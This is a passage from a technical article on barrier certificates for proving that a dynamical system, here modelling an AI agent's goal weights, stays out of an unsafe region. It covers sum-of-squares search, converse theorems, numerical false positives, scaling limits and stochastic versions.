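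The gap widens near the tipping point. For a limit of 0.39, the same construction needs degree 62. The function B = x − 0.39 still satisfies the λ condition with λ = x(1 − x), because the rate of B equals λB − 0.01x(1 − x).

Another remedy is to shrink the domain to 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.4. There x never grows, so B = x − 0.3 satisfies the everywhere condition. A state that starts at or below 0.3 would have to cross the barrier before leaving the smaller domain, so the safety guarantee still holds on the original domain. With one variable, it is easy to see which part of the domain to leave out, but with twenty goal weights the designer may not know beforehand.

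### Convex searches and larger regions

The boundary condition demands the least of the three, and x − 0.3 passes it immediately, but it has a disadvantage when a computer has to find B.

A search is *convex* if every weighted average of two acceptable answers is also acceptable. Algorithms for convex problems can improve a guess step by step without getting stuck at an answer that is better only than those near it. The everywhere condition makes the search convex because if B₁ and B₂ both satisfy it, any weighted average of them has the right signs, and its rate, being the average of two rates that are at most zero, is also at most zero. The same reasoning applies to the λ condition once the designer has fixed λ as a constant or a polynomial.

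The set of functions that meet the boundary condition is not convex, because the average of two such functions, B₁ and B₂, can be zero at a state where neither of them is, and the condition does not restrict their rates of change there. Searching for B and λ together is not a convex problem either, because it involves the product of two unknowns. The usual method is to fix one while improving the other.

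| Condition | Does B = x − 0.3 pass in Model A? | Is the search for B convex? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of B at most zero everywhere | No | Yes |
| Rate of B below zero where B = 0 | Yes | No |
| Rate of B at most λB, λ constant | No | Yes, for a fixed λ |
| Rate of B at most λB, λ polynomial | Yes, with λ = 0.8x | Yes, for a fixed λ |

Dai, Gan and colleagues (2013), in *Barrier Certificates Revisited*, tried to loosen the condition further while keeping the search convex. They allow the rate of change of B to be at most αB + βB², where α is negative. A larger β accepts more functions, but the search is certain to stay convex only if β is zero or negative. With a positive β, the average of two acceptable functions may exceed the limit, because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares.

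The choice of condition also affects how much of the domain a certificate covers. All three conditions prove that the region B ≤ 0 is invariant, including any states in it outside the starting set. Under the everywhere condition, B never rises, so the region B ≤ c is also invariant for every number c. Ames and colleagues criticize Lyapunov functions for the same excess. In Model A, B = x − 0.3 fails the everywhere condition because meeting it would make x ≤ 0.5 invariant, which it is not.

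Wang, Han and Egerstedt (2018), in *Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares*, give an example of how the excess can shrink the certified region. Their system has two variables, with x₁ changing at the rate x₂ and x₂ at the rate −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂. The starting set is a disc of radius 0.5 centred on (1.5, −1), and the unsafe set is a disc of the same radius centred on (−1.4, −1.6). They computed one certificate under the everywhere condition and another under a looser condition that lets B rise, but with a limit on the rate that tightens as B nears zero. (With a linear limit, this is the λ condition with a negative constant.) In their figure, the region certified under the looser condition is much larger. They report no areas, and a single example cannot show how large the gain usually is.

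Sometimes the designer wants a smaller region. Kong and colleagues recommend a negative λ to fit the region more tightly around the states the system can reach, which matters when the unsafe set lies close to those states. A looser condition can help the designer get either a larger region or a tighter one, because more functions satisfy it and the designer can choose among them.

The everywhere condition is the stronger of the two only where B is negative, not in general as Kong and colleagues claim. Where B is positive, a negative λ requires B to fall at a definite rate, while the everywhere condition allows it to stay constant.

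### When a safe system has a certificate

If a search finds no certificate, the system may be unsafe, or it may be safe but have no certificate. *Converse theorems* give conditions under which a safe system must have a certificate.

Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, begin with a four-state system. It starts in state 1 and can move from 1 to 2, and from 2 to 3 or 4. State 4 is unsafe. A certificate assigns each state a number that never rises along a move but is higher at 4 than at 1. No such numbers exist here, because the system can move from 1 through 2 to 4. If the move between 2 and 4 went the other way, the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 1 would work. Linear programming duality, a standard result in optimization, implies that such a system always has either suitable numbers or a path to the unsafe state.

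They extended this argument to continuous motion. Their theorem covers the everywhere condition when the domain, the starting set and the unsafe set are all bounded and include their edges. If some function also falls strictly along the motion at every point of the domain, the system is safe exactly when a certificate exists. Such a function exists, for example, if every trajectory leaves the neighbourhood of the domain within some fixed time.

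The assumption fails whenever the domain contains an equilibrium or a closed loop. No function can fall at an equilibrium, and none can fall all the way round a loop and still return to its starting value. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent whose goals settle down, or alternate like those of Reverdy's patrol robot, if the domain includes the resting point or the loop. Prajna and Rantzer suggest cutting a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium out of the domain. This is valid if trajectories can only enter the neighbourhood or only leave it, and if it touches neither the starting set nor the unsafe set. The assumption is also not necessary for a certificate to exist, since Model A has three equilibria in its domain and still has the certificate of degree eight.

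Later work replaced this assumption with robustness. *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (Ratschan, 2017) credits Rafael Wisniewski and Christoffer Sloth with introducing the idea, but says their result applies only to Morse–Smale systems. Roughly, the long-run behaviour of these systems consists of finitely many equilibria and closed loops, in a pattern that small changes to the update rule preserve.

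Ratschan removed that restriction. He calls a system *robustly safe* if, for some margin ε, it stays out of the unsafe set even when its rate of change is wrong by up to ε at every moment. He proved that every robustly safe system has a certificate that satisfies the boundary condition, provided that the starting and unsafe sets do not touch and the states outside the unsafe set form a bounded region.

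His construction starts from the set V of all states the system could reach with errors of up to ε. An undisturbed trajectory can cross the edge of V only once, and only inwards. Near that edge, B can therefore be the time left until the state enters V, or minus the time since it entered. B then changes at a rate of −1 along the trajectory. The rest of the proof extends B to the other states and smooths it.

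Model A shows why the theorem needs the margin. Let the starting set be x ≤ 0.4 and the unsafe set be x ≥ 0.5. The system is safe because x ≤ 0.4 is invariant, but it is not robustly safe, because even a tiny upward error at 0.4 would push the weight past the tipping point.

No function can satisfy the boundary condition here. B is at most zero at 0.4 and positive at 0.5, so there is a last point between them, possibly 0.4 itself, where B is zero. Neither the slope of B nor the rate of x can be negative at that point, so the rate of B is not negative. No function can satisfy the everywhere condition either. A state just above 0.4 rises to 0.5, so B could be no higher at 0.5 than just above 0.4. Since B is continuous and at most zero at 0.4, it could not be positive at 0.5. B = x − 0.4 satisfies the λ condition with λ = x(1 − x), because the rate of B is then λB. So a system that is safe without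 any margin can still have a certificate, but Ratschan's theorem does not guarantee one.

Ending the starting set at 0.39 instead leaves a margin for error. The rate there is about −0.0024, so the state cannot rise past that point if the error in the rate is smaller than that, and the theorem's guarantee holds again. Requiring a margin loses little when the state describes an agent's goals, because nobody has an exact update rule for them and a proof that a tiny error could overturn would be of little use.

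Later papers extend this result. *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions* (Maghenem and Ghanbarpour, 2022) proves that a system is robustly safe exactly when it has a barrier function, even if the safe region is unbounded and a starting state has several possible futures. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) covers systems that a controller can correct and defines an extended kind of control barrier function that exists for every safe set.

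These theorems show that a certificate exists, but not that it has a simple formula. Ratschan's B depends on the set of reachable states, which barrier certificates are meant to avoid computing. On a bounded domain, a polynomial can approximate his smooth function and its first derivatives as closely as needed, so a robustly safe system also has a polynomial certificate of some degree. The theorem does not limit that degree, so a failed search at degree four or six does not show that the system is unsafe.

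## Building the certificate as a polynomial

In 2004, Prajna and Jadbabaie gave a practical method for finding certificates, and researchers still follow its main steps. It works when the update rule is a polynomial and polynomial inequalities describe the starting set, the unsafe set and the domain. A computer searches for a polynomial B and an algebraic proof that B meets the conditions.

### From inequalities to a computation

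The designer first chooses a degree for B and leaves its coefficients unknown. With two goal weights and degree two,

B = b₀ + b₁x + b₂y + b₃x² + b₄xy + b₅y²,

so the computer has to find six numbers. At degree four it would have to find 15.

Each condition on B requires a polynomial to be nonnegative on a particular set. On the starting set, the polynomial is −B. On the unsafe set, it is B minus a small positive constant, which keeps B strictly above zero. For the λ condition, it is λB minus the rate of change of B, and the set is the whole domain.

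Conditions like these are hard to test exactly. Ahmadi and Majumdar (2017), in *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization*, illustrate this with the puzzle of splitting a list of whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ into two groups with equal totals. The polynomial

(x₁² − 1)² + … + (xₙ² − 1)² + (a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)²

is zero only when every x is 1 or −1 and the last bracket is zero. The numbers with x = 1 then have the same total as the numbers with x = −1. A proof that this polynomial always stays above some positive number would therefore prove that no equal split exists, and nobody knows a method that settles every such puzzle quickly.

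The method avoids this difficulty by replacing "never negative" with a stronger requirement that a computer can check. The polynomial must be a *sum of squares*, such as (x − 2y)² + 3y². The square of a real number is never negative, so neither is a sum of squares.

A sum of squares is non-negative everywhere, though, while −B needs to be non-negative only on the starting set. A *multiplier* limits the requirement to that set. Let g be a polynomial that is non-negative on the starting set and negative outside it. The computer looks for a multiplier τ such that τ and −B − τg are both sums of squares. Then −B equals a sum of squares plus τg. On the starting set both terms are non-negative, so −B is too. Outside it, τg may be negative, so −B may be as well. The conditions on the unsafe set and the domain use their own multipliers.

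Using multipliers sacrifices little generality in principle. Mihai Putinar proved in 1993 that they exist for every polynomial that is strictly positive on a bounded set, provided the inequalities describing the set meet a mild technical condition. But the multipliers may need a high degree.

A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it has a *Gram matrix* that is *positive semidefinite*. A Gram matrix of a polynomial is a symmetric table of numbers with one row and one column for each monomial up to half the polynomial's degree. *Monomials* are products of variables, such as x, y² or xy. When every number in the table is multiplied by the monomials of its row and column, the results add up to the polynomial. The matrix is positive semidefinite if this sum is never negative, whatever numbers replace the monomials.

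Most polynomials have many Gram matrices, and only some may be positive semidefinite. For example, with the monomials x², xy and y², one Gram matrix of x⁴ − x²y² + y⁴ has 1, −1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It is not positive semidefinite, because it has a negative diagonal entry. But x²y² is both the square of xy and the product of x² and y², so changing the middle entry to 1 and the top-right and bottom-left entries to −1 leaves the polynomial unchanged. The new matrix is positive semidefinite and gives the sum of squares (x² − y²)² + (xy)².

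This search can be automated as a *semidefinite program*, a problem with linear equations in which certain matrices must be positive semidefinite. The equations match the coefficients on the two sides of each identity, and the unknowns are the entries of the Gram matrices and the coefficients of B and its multipliers. The problem is convex, and for a fixed degree the amount of computation grows only as a power of the number of variables.

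Dai and colleagues outline a standard algorithm for solving it. The algorithm starts with a matrix strictly inside the permitted set and a bound on how far the result could still improve. Each step uses Newton's method to narrow the gap between the two. The algorithm stops when the gap falls below a threshold, so the answer usually has a small error.

### Model B by hand

Model B is small enough to do all of this on paper. Suppose the agent starts within 0.5 of its intended goal state, so x² + y² ≤ 0.25, and the designer wants to rule out every state with y ≥ 1. One candidate is B = x² + y² − 0.81, which is at most zero on the disc of radius 0.9.

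On the starting set, g is 0.25 − x² − y², and a multiplier of 1 is enough:

−B = 0.56 + (0.25 − x² − y²).

On the unsafe set, g is y − 1, and the multiplier is 2:

B = x² + (y − 1)² + 2(y − 1) + 0.19.

So B is at least 0.19 wherever y ≥ 1. For the last condition, the rate of B is −2x² − 2y² + 2y⁴, as before, because the constant in B does not affect it. This gives

minus the rate of B = 2x² + 0.38y² + 2x²y² + 2y²(0.81 − x² − y²).

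The final bracket is −B, so the rate of B is 2y²B minus a sum of squares, which is the λ condition with λ = 2y². The condition holds everywhere in the plane, so this proof does not need the square domain used earlier, and the whole disc of radius 0.9 is invariant.

The sum of squares in the last identity has this Gram matrix:

| | x | y | xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
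| xy | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A matrix with zeros off the diagonal is positive semidefinite when no diagonal entry is negative, so this one passes.

For a disc of radius r, the same calculation puts 2(1 − r²) in place of 0.38. That entry is zero at r = 1 and negative for larger discs. No proof could certify these larger discs, because the state can leave them. At the point x = 0, y = r, the rate of change of x² + y² is 2r²(r² − 1), which is positive when r exceeds 1. At the top of a disc of radius 1.1, for example, y rises at a rate of 0.231. A region of another shape might extend further than 1 in some directions, but B would need more terms to describe it.

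### When B and λ are both unknown

The calculation above started with a suitable λ. If the computer has to find λ as well as B, it meets products of unknowns. Let B = x² + y² − c and λ = my², where c and m are unknown. Then

λB − rate of B = 2x² + (2 − mc)y² + mx²y² + (m − 2)y⁴.

At x = 0 only the y² and y⁴ terms remain, so this polynomial is never negative exactly when m is at least 2 and mc is at most 2. The product mc makes the problem *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in either m or c when the other is fixed, but not in both together. A semidefinite program cannot contain such a product. The joint search is also not convex. In Model B, the pairs m = 2, c = 1 and m = 8, c = 0.25 both satisfy the condition, but their average, m = 5, c = 0.625, gives mc = 3.125, which is above the limit of 2.

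The usual alternation between B and λ needs an initial barrier. Prajna and Jadbabaie suggest starting with one that meets the everywhere condition, because a convex search can find it. Wang and colleagues start from a level of a Lyapunov function. In each round, they fix the barrier and search for multipliers, then fix the multipliers and search for a barrier that certifies a larger region. The region's volume usually has no explicit formula, so they use the sum of the diagonal entries of the barrier's coefficient matrix instead, and stop when that sum no longer grows.

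The alternation can get stuck below the largest possible c. Suppose a search for Model B starts with c = 0.25. Any m from 2 to 8 then works, and a solver might return 5. With m fixed at 5, c can rise to 0.4. But m = 5 still works at c = 0.4, so the search may stop with a disc of radius 0.63, although a radius of almost 1 was possible. To make this less likely, Wang and colleagues choose the multipliers that leave the largest margin in the barrier condition. In this example, m = 2 leaves the largest margin in the y² term, and the next round can raise c almost to 1.

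A designer who builds the system can also leave its law of motion unknown and solve for it together with the certificate. In *Learning Barrier-Certified Polynomial Dynamical Systems for Obstacle Avoidance with Robots*, Schonger, Kussaba and colleagues (2024) fit a robot's law of motion to human demonstrations while searching for a Lyapunov function and a barrier certificate in the same computation. An extra constraint excludes barriers that cut across the demonstrated paths. They also repair the faulty boundary condition of 2004 by requiring B's rate of change to be at most zero in a narrow band around B = 0. In principle, a designer could choose the update rule for an agent's goal state and its certificate together in the same way.

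### Polynomials that the method misses

Some polynomials are never negative and yet are not sums of squares. David Hilbert proved in 1888 that the two properties coincide for polynomials of degree four in two variables, which covers the conditions in Model B, but not for polynomials in general. As Ahmadi and Majumdar recount, his proof gave no example of a polynomial with only the first property, and explicit ones appeared only in the 1960s, starting with the work of Theodore Motzkin. His polynomial is

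M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

M is never negative because the average of three non-negative numbers is at least the cube root of their product. For x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1, that cube root is x²y², so the three add up to at least 3x²y².

To see why M is not a sum of squares, suppose it were the sum of the squares of some polynomials q. M has degree six, so each q has degree at most three. When y = 0, M equals 1 for every x, so the squares add up to 1 and no q can contain a power of x alone. By the same argument, none can contain a power of y alone. That leaves the monomials 1, xy, x²y and xy². The only way to get x²y² by multiplying two of these is to square xy, so the coefficient of x²y² in M would be a sum of squared real numbers. This is impossible because the coefficient is −3 and a sum of squared real numbers can't be negative.

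A multiplier can rescue the proof here too. The product (1 + x² + y²)M is equal to

(x²y − y)² + (xy² − x)² + (x²y² − 1)² + ¼(xy³ − x³y)² + ¾(xy³ + x³y − 2xy)²,

and because 1 + x² + y² is always positive, M cannot be negative. Emil Artin later proved that every non-negative polynomial is a sum of squares of fractions of polynomials, so a proof of this kind always exists. Its price is a higher degree and a larger Gram matrix.

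A search can fail on a safe system because the degree is too low, because a non-negative polynomial is not a sum of squares, or because an alternating search started in a bad place. In a two-variable example from Dai and colleagues, the λ condition with a constant λ produced a certificate only at degree eight, while their looser condition produced one at degree six.

The constant-λ search found no certificate for the same update rule with a different unsafe set. Dai and colleagues then proved safety with a pair of functions, neither of which is a certificate on its own. The first confines the state to a region, and the second has to satisfy its rate condition only inside that region.

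### False certificates

A solver can also report success when it has failed, because it works in *floating-point* arithmetic, which rounds every number to about 16 digits. In Model B, let B = x² + y² − c with c = 1 + 10⁻⁹, so that B ≤ 0 describes a disc slightly too large to be invariant. With λ = 2y², the y² entry of the Gram matrix is −2 × 10⁻⁹. Solvers commonly tolerate errors of around 10⁻⁸, so they may accept this matrix as positive semidefinite.

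Some false certificates are wrong by a wider margin. Dai and colleagues ran one search with SOSTOOLS, a widely used package that translates sum-of-squares problems into semidefinite programs, and it reported complete success with no numerical error. Their plot of the result showed that the state could cross the supposed barrier towards the unsafe set. In their experience, such errors are more likely with larger matrices and higher polynomial degrees.

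One remedy is to convert the solver's answer into exact fractions. If a solver returned 0.3800001 for the middle entry in Model B, a person could round it to 0.38, multiply out the identity and confirm that it holds exactly. In larger problems, rounding usually breaks the identity, so the Gram matrix needs a small correction to restore it. The corrected matrix is still positive semidefinite if the original was positive semidefinite with some margin. *Exact safety verification of hybrid systems using sums-of-squares representation* describes a method of this type, which first refines the numerical answer and then recovers rational coefficients that satisfy the conditions exactly.

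Dai and colleagues instead give the finished polynomials to CADpsd, a program that decides by exact algebra whether a polynomial is ever negative. The checks in their four examples took between 0.2 and 20 seconds. They say a few seconds is typical for polynomials of degree at most six with fewer than five variables. But the underlying method's worst-case running time grows as 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ for n variables. A logic solver for real arithmetic can do a similar job by searching for a state that violates a condition. If the solver is exact, it can also prove that no such state exists.

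### Update rules that are not polynomials

Many laws of motion contain sines, exponentials or square roots. One way to handle them is to approximate each with a polynomial and prove safety for every possible approximation error. Another is *lifting*, which treats each non-polynomial term as an extra state variable with its own update rule.

*Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) applies lifting to a turning vehicle and to a multirotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. The heading or tilt θ enters both models only through its cosine c and sine s. If θ changes at the rate ω, then c changes at the rate −sω and s at the rate cω, and both rates are polynomials. The proof uses the equation c² + s² = 1 by multiplying c² + s² − 1 by a polynomial. This polynomial can have either sign because the expression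 it multiplies is always zero.

Lifting replaces θ with two new variables, so the vehicle model grows from five variables to six and the drone model from six to seven. For comparison, Chaubey and colleagues divided the circle into 16 sectors and approximated the cosine and sine by straight lines in each. Checking four extreme cases of the approximation error in each sector gave 64 rate conditions, compared with one for the lifted model.

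| Model | Method | States certified | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 16 sectors | 51.1% | 32.8 min |
| Vehicle | Lifting | 55.9% | 5.9 min |
| Drone | 16 sectors | 51.9% | 170.3 min |
| Drone | Lifting | 56.0% | 114.4 min |

The percentages are shares of 10,000 randomly chosen states, and the times are how long the search took to come within one percentage point of its best result. B had degree four throughout, and the search also had to find a steering rule, which it did by alternation. Chaubey and colleagues also tried a method that fixes the controls in advance and collects several barriers one at a time, which makes each step convex. With lifting and 1,000 sample states, this method took only about 12 seconds of solver time for the vehicle and 26 for the drone. They checked the certificates again after the search, using multipliers of degree up to 12, because a low-degree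 check can fail to confirm a true inequality.

Lifting could also help with the models of motivation described earlier. Reverdy's patrol robot uses its distance d from a beacon, which involves a square root. If p and q are the robot's coordinates measured from the beacon, then d² = p² + q², and d changes at the rate (p × rate of p + q × rate of q)/d. Multiplying every rate by d removes this fraction, as long as the robot never reaches the beacon.

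If the S-shaped curve in the Sheffield model is the standard logistic curve, s = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), the rate of change of s is s(1 − s) times that of u, so it is a polynomial whenever u's is. Polynomial constraints can keep s between 0 and 1, but they cannot express exactly which s belongs to each u. The proof must therefore cover combinations of s and u that never occur, and it may fail because of them. The cosine and sine avoid this problem because requiring their squares to sum to 1 allows only pairs that can occur.

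Each lifted term also makes the problem larger, so a neural network with thousands of S-shaped functions would need thousands of extra variables.

### How the problem grows

For a polynomial of degree four in n variables, the Gram matrix has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 rows, one for each monomial of degree at most two.

| Variables | Rows, degree 4 | Different entries, degree 4 | Rows, degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
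| 2 | 6 | 21 | 10 |
| 10 | 66 | 2,211 | 286 |
| 20 | 231 | 26,796 | 1,771 |
| 50 | 1,326 | 879,801 | 23,426 |
| 4,096 | 8,394,753 | about 3.5 × 10¹³ | about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |

The last row matters for language models because a model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers it computes internally for each token, has 4,096 entries in many of the smaller models. Just storing a single degree-four Gram matrix for it would take about 280 terabytes.

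In 2017, Ahmadi and Majumdar estimated that problems without special structure were practical only up to a handful of variables, or perhaps a dozen, for polynomials of degree four and six. *Safety Verification of Controlled Advanced Life Support System Using Barrier Certificates*, an early attempt near that limit, dealt with carbon dioxide and oxygen levels in a life-support system with ten state variables and six operating modes. The 2026 results for the vehicle and the drone, with six and seven variables after lifting, suggest that general-purpose searches remain in this range, although steering makes those problems harder than a simple safety check.

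Uncertainty about the update rule makes the problem even larger. *Data-Driven Safety Verification using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes* (2025) estimates the possible update rules from data. Its first formulation treats the unknown entries of the rule as variables alongside the state. With one input, a two-dimensional system has 11 variables and a five-dimensional system has 41. This formulation was feasible only in two dimensions on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. A second formulation produced a certificate of degree five for a five-dimensional system.

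That work used TSSOS, a program that exploits *sparsity*, the absence of most possible monomials. Suppose each of 50 goal weights affects only its two neighbours in a chain, and B is a sum of 50 functions of one weight each. Every term in the rate of B then involves at most three neighbouring weights. If the rate has degree four, the search can use 48 Gram matrices with 10 rows each instead of one with 1,326, which reduces the number of different entries from 879,801 to 2,640. A constant λ preserves this structure, but a polynomial λ would put distant weights in the same term. The smaller search may also miss a certificate that the larger one would find. Language models have much less sparsity to exploit, because most of their hidden numbers influence most others.

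Ahmadi and Majumdar proposed a stricter condition on the Gram matrix, which a faster type of solver can handle. In *DSOS* optimization, each diagonal entry must be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Any such matrix is positive semidefinite, and the condition can be written as linear inequalities, so a linear program can replace the semidefinite one. The matrix for Model B meets this condition because its off-diagonal entries are all zero.

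The polynomial (x + 2y)² fails the diagonal dominance test because its matrix has rows 1, 2 and 2, 4, and the diagonal entry in the first row is smaller than the other entry. *SDSOS* optimization allows the variables to be rescaled first. If 2y is treated as a single variable, every entry becomes 1 and the polynomial passes. This requires a second-order cone program, which is usually slower to solve than a linear program but faster than a semidefinite one. Even with rescaling, the test misses some squares, such as (x + y + z)².

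These relaxations are much faster to solve, according to *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (2019), but they may give worse answers than a full sum-of-squares search. In August 2026, *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) still listed SDSOS as future work for handling higher-dimensional systems.

Linear programming can also prove that a polynomial is positive on a box by writing it in *Bernstein* form, a weighted sum of special polynomials that are never negative on the box. If all the coefficients are positive, the polynomial is positive there too. The certificate for Model A relied on the polynomial (x − 0.3)² + 0.07. On the interval from 0 to 1, its Bernstein coefficients of degree two are 0.16, −0.14 and 0.56, so the test is inconclusive. At degree four they are 0.16, 0.01, 0.027, 0.21 and 0.56, which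 are all positive and so prove that the polynomial is positive on the interval. *On Polynomial Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2025) compares this approach with sums of squares for systems with random noise.

The faster solvers do not reduce the number of entries in a Gram matrix. A DSOS program of degree four for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers would still have about 3.5 × 10¹³ unknowns. At degree two, the matrix has only 4,097 rows. But if B has degree two, its rate generally has degree two only when the update rule is linear. Model A has two separate resting states with a tipping point between them, which a linear rule cannot produce.

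## Outside pressure, random noise and step-by-step updates

The proofs so far assume that only the update rule moves the goal state, and that it moves smoothly. In practice, an agent faces pressure from people who want it to pursue other goals, chooses its words partly at random, and changes in discrete steps, such as one token, one training update or one edit to its own instructions. Barrier certificates can account for all of this, but the conditions on B change, and with random noise the certificate usually guarantees safety only with some probability.

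### Pressure of limited size

Suppose an outside influence adds a push d to the rate of change. In Model A, the weight on the unintended goal then changes at the rate x(1 − x)(x − 0.4) + d. The push can vary over time in any way, as long as it never exceeds a known maximum. Prajna covers this case by requiring the inequality for B's rate to hold for every relevant state and every permitted push. The earlier proofs still work because B's rate obeys the inequality at each moment, whatever the push is.

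At x = 0.3 the rate without a push is −0.021, so the set x ≤ 0.3 stays invariant under any upward push below 0.021. The boundary that withstands the largest upward push is the point where the weight falls fastest. The slope of the rate is zero there, so −3x² + 2.8x − 0.4 = 0, and the solution below the tipping point is about 0.176.

| Boundary | Upward push it withstands |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0166 |
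| 0.1 | 0.0270 |
| 0.176 | 0.0325 |
| 0.3 | 0.0210 |
| 0.39 | 0.0024 |

Under a steady push of 0.021, a weight that starts at zero rises to about 0.068 and stops there. Under a steady push of 0.04, no boundary below the tipping point contains the weight. It passes 0.4 after about 28 units of time, and removing the push after that does not bring it back down.

Model B behaves similarly. On a circle of radius r, the rate of change of x² + y² is at most −2r² + 2r⁴ without a push, and a push of size D adds at most 2rD. The disc therefore withstands a push in any direction if D is less than r(1 − r²). This limit is 0.171 for the disc of radius 0.9, and it reaches its maximum of about 0.385 at a radius of about 0.577. A designer therefore has to balance giving the goals more room to change against making the region more resistant to pressure.

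In a sum-of-squares search, the push becomes an extra variable with its own multiplier. If the push adds to the rate, as it does here, B's rate is linear in the push and the computer only needs to check the push's extreme values. But 20 goal weights with independent pushes have about a million combinations of extremes, so using extra variables may take less computation.

Sometimes the designer knows more about the push than its maximum size. If the push is constant or changes slowly, Prajna lets B depend on the push as well as the state, which can prove safety where the worst-case condition fails. He also treats inputs with limited total energy. In Model A, a limit on the total push also limits the weight. Below 0.4 the weight never rises by itself, so a weight that starts at 0.1 can rise by no more than the sum of all the pushes. If that sum is at most 0.2, the weight never exceeds 0.3,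 even without a separate limit on each push.

Nobody knows the maximum push on an agent's goals. The drift scores from the stock-market experiments do not give this maximum, because they do not measure how fast a message moves a goal weight. Someone deliberately trying to change the agent's goals also has no reason to respect a limit. An error in the update rule can be treated as a push too, if someone can bound it.

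### The expected rate of change

A standard model of random noise adds a random amount to each variable over any short time t. The amount comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ√t, where σ is the strength of the noise. A normal distribution has no maximum, so the worst-case method doesn't apply.

The alternative is to control the expected rate of change of B, averaged over the noise. Mathematicians call this rate the *generator* of B. It differs from the ordinary rate because the noise affects the average of a curved function. If x is 0 and noise moves it to 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, the average of x is still 0 but the average of x² has risen to 0.01. When independent noise of strength σ acts on each variable,

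generator of B = ordinary rate of B + ½σ² × (sum of the second derivatives of B).

Each second derivative measures how sharply B curves in one variable. For V = x² + y² in Model B, both second derivatives are 2. Noise of strength 0.05 in each coordinate therefore adds ½ × 0.0025 × 4 = 0.005 to the generator, which becomes −2x² − 2y² + 2y⁴ + 0.005.

If the generator of B is never positive, B is a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected future value, given everything that has happened so far, is never above its present value. A gambler's wealth is a supermartingale if every game is fair or unfavourable to her. Suppose she starts with £9, never borrows, and stops if she reaches £81. If she reaches £81 with probability p, her expected final wealth is at least £81 × p. Her expected final wealth cannot exceed £9, so p is at most 1/9.

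*Ville's inequality* is the general form of this result. If a supermartingale is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches a positive level L is at most its starting value divided by L. The bound can fail if the value can go negative. For example, a gambler with unlimited credit can double her stake after each loss in a fair game until she wins, so she comes out ahead with probability 1.

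Prajna builds a certificate on this inequality. B must be at most γ on the starting set, at least 1 on the unsafe set and at least 0 everywhere, and its generator must never be positive. The chance of ever reaching the unsafe set is then at most γ. (B therefore has a different scale here. It is never negative, and the level B = 1 takes over the role that B = 0 had before.)

For example, suppose the noise in Model A is proportional to the weight, with σ = 0.1x. The function B = x/0.3 has a second derivative of zero, so its generator equals its rate of change without noise, which is at most zero below the tipping point. An agent whose weight starts at 0.15 therefore has at most a 50 per cent chance of ever reaching 0.3.

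This estimate is very pessimistic. If B is instead the fifteenth power of x/0.3, its generator is

15B × [0.07 − (1 − x)(0.4 − x)],

which is at most zero for every x up to 0.3. The starting value of B is now one half to the power 15, so the chance is at most about 0.003 per cent. The system is the same and only the certificate has changed.

Prajna found a similar dependence on degree in a two-variable system. The variable x₁ changes at the rate x₂, and x₂ changes at the rate −x₁ − x₂ − 0.5x₁³, with noise of strength σ on x₂. The state starts within 0.1 of the point (−2, 0), and the unsafe set is x₂ ≥ 2.25. The table gives his upper bounds on the probability of reaching the unsafe set.

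| Noise σ | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 | Degree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.847 | 0.792 | 0.771 |
| 0.25 | 0.848 | 0.616 | 0.472 | 0.412 |
| 0.1 | 0.824 | 0.450 | 0.257 | 0.157 |

The calculation stops tracking the state once it comes within 0.5 of the origin, so these bounds cover its approach to the equilibrium but not the time it spends nearby.

### A refuted guarantee

Replacing the rate of B with its generator in the λ condition does not guarantee that the state stays safe, although *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) stated a theorem to that effect. In terms of B, the theorem's condition was that the generator is at most −B wherever B is negative, and its conclusion was that the state stays safe for all time with probability one.

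The theorem is false, as So, Clark and Fan showed in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (2023). Their counterexample is a state x that moves by noise alone, with x ≥ 0 as the safe set and B = −x. The generator of B is zero, which is below −B whenever x is positive, so the condition holds. But if x starts at zero, it has a 50 per cent chance of being negative at any given later time.

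The published proof followed the state from one crossing of a chosen level to the next and assumed these crossings would eventually cover all of time. But a path of pure noise crosses a level infinitely often in an instant, so the proof does not cover any time after that instant. Five later papers listed by So and colleagues had used the guarantee.

Without noise, B can approach zero ever more slowly and never reach it. Noise of constant strength will sometimes carry it across. To prevent this, the average speed away from the boundary must grow without limit, and fast enough, as the state approaches. For σ = 1 and a distance h to the boundary, So and colleagues show that an average speed of 1/(2h) keeps the state from ever reaching the boundary, whereas 1/√h leaves some chance that it will. A polynomial update rule cannot supply either speed, because its rates are bounded in any bounded region.

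### Steady noise and limited time

If noise acts in every direction and keeps its strength everywhere, the state eventually leaves any bounded region. From any state in the region, the noise has at least a fixed chance p > 0 of carrying it out within one unit of time. The chance of staying inside for n units is therefore at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows.

For the same reason, no useful supermartingale exists in such a region. B would have to be at least 1 outside it and smaller somewhere within, so it would have a lowest point inside. All its slopes are zero there, so the update rule has no effect on its expected value, while the noise can only move B upwards. (If B is flat at its lowest point, a theorem called the maximum principle gives the same conclusion.)

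In *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, Steinhardt and Tedrake therefore let the expected value of B rise, but no faster than a known rate c. They call such a function a *c-martingale*. It gives an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe region, and this bound grows with time.

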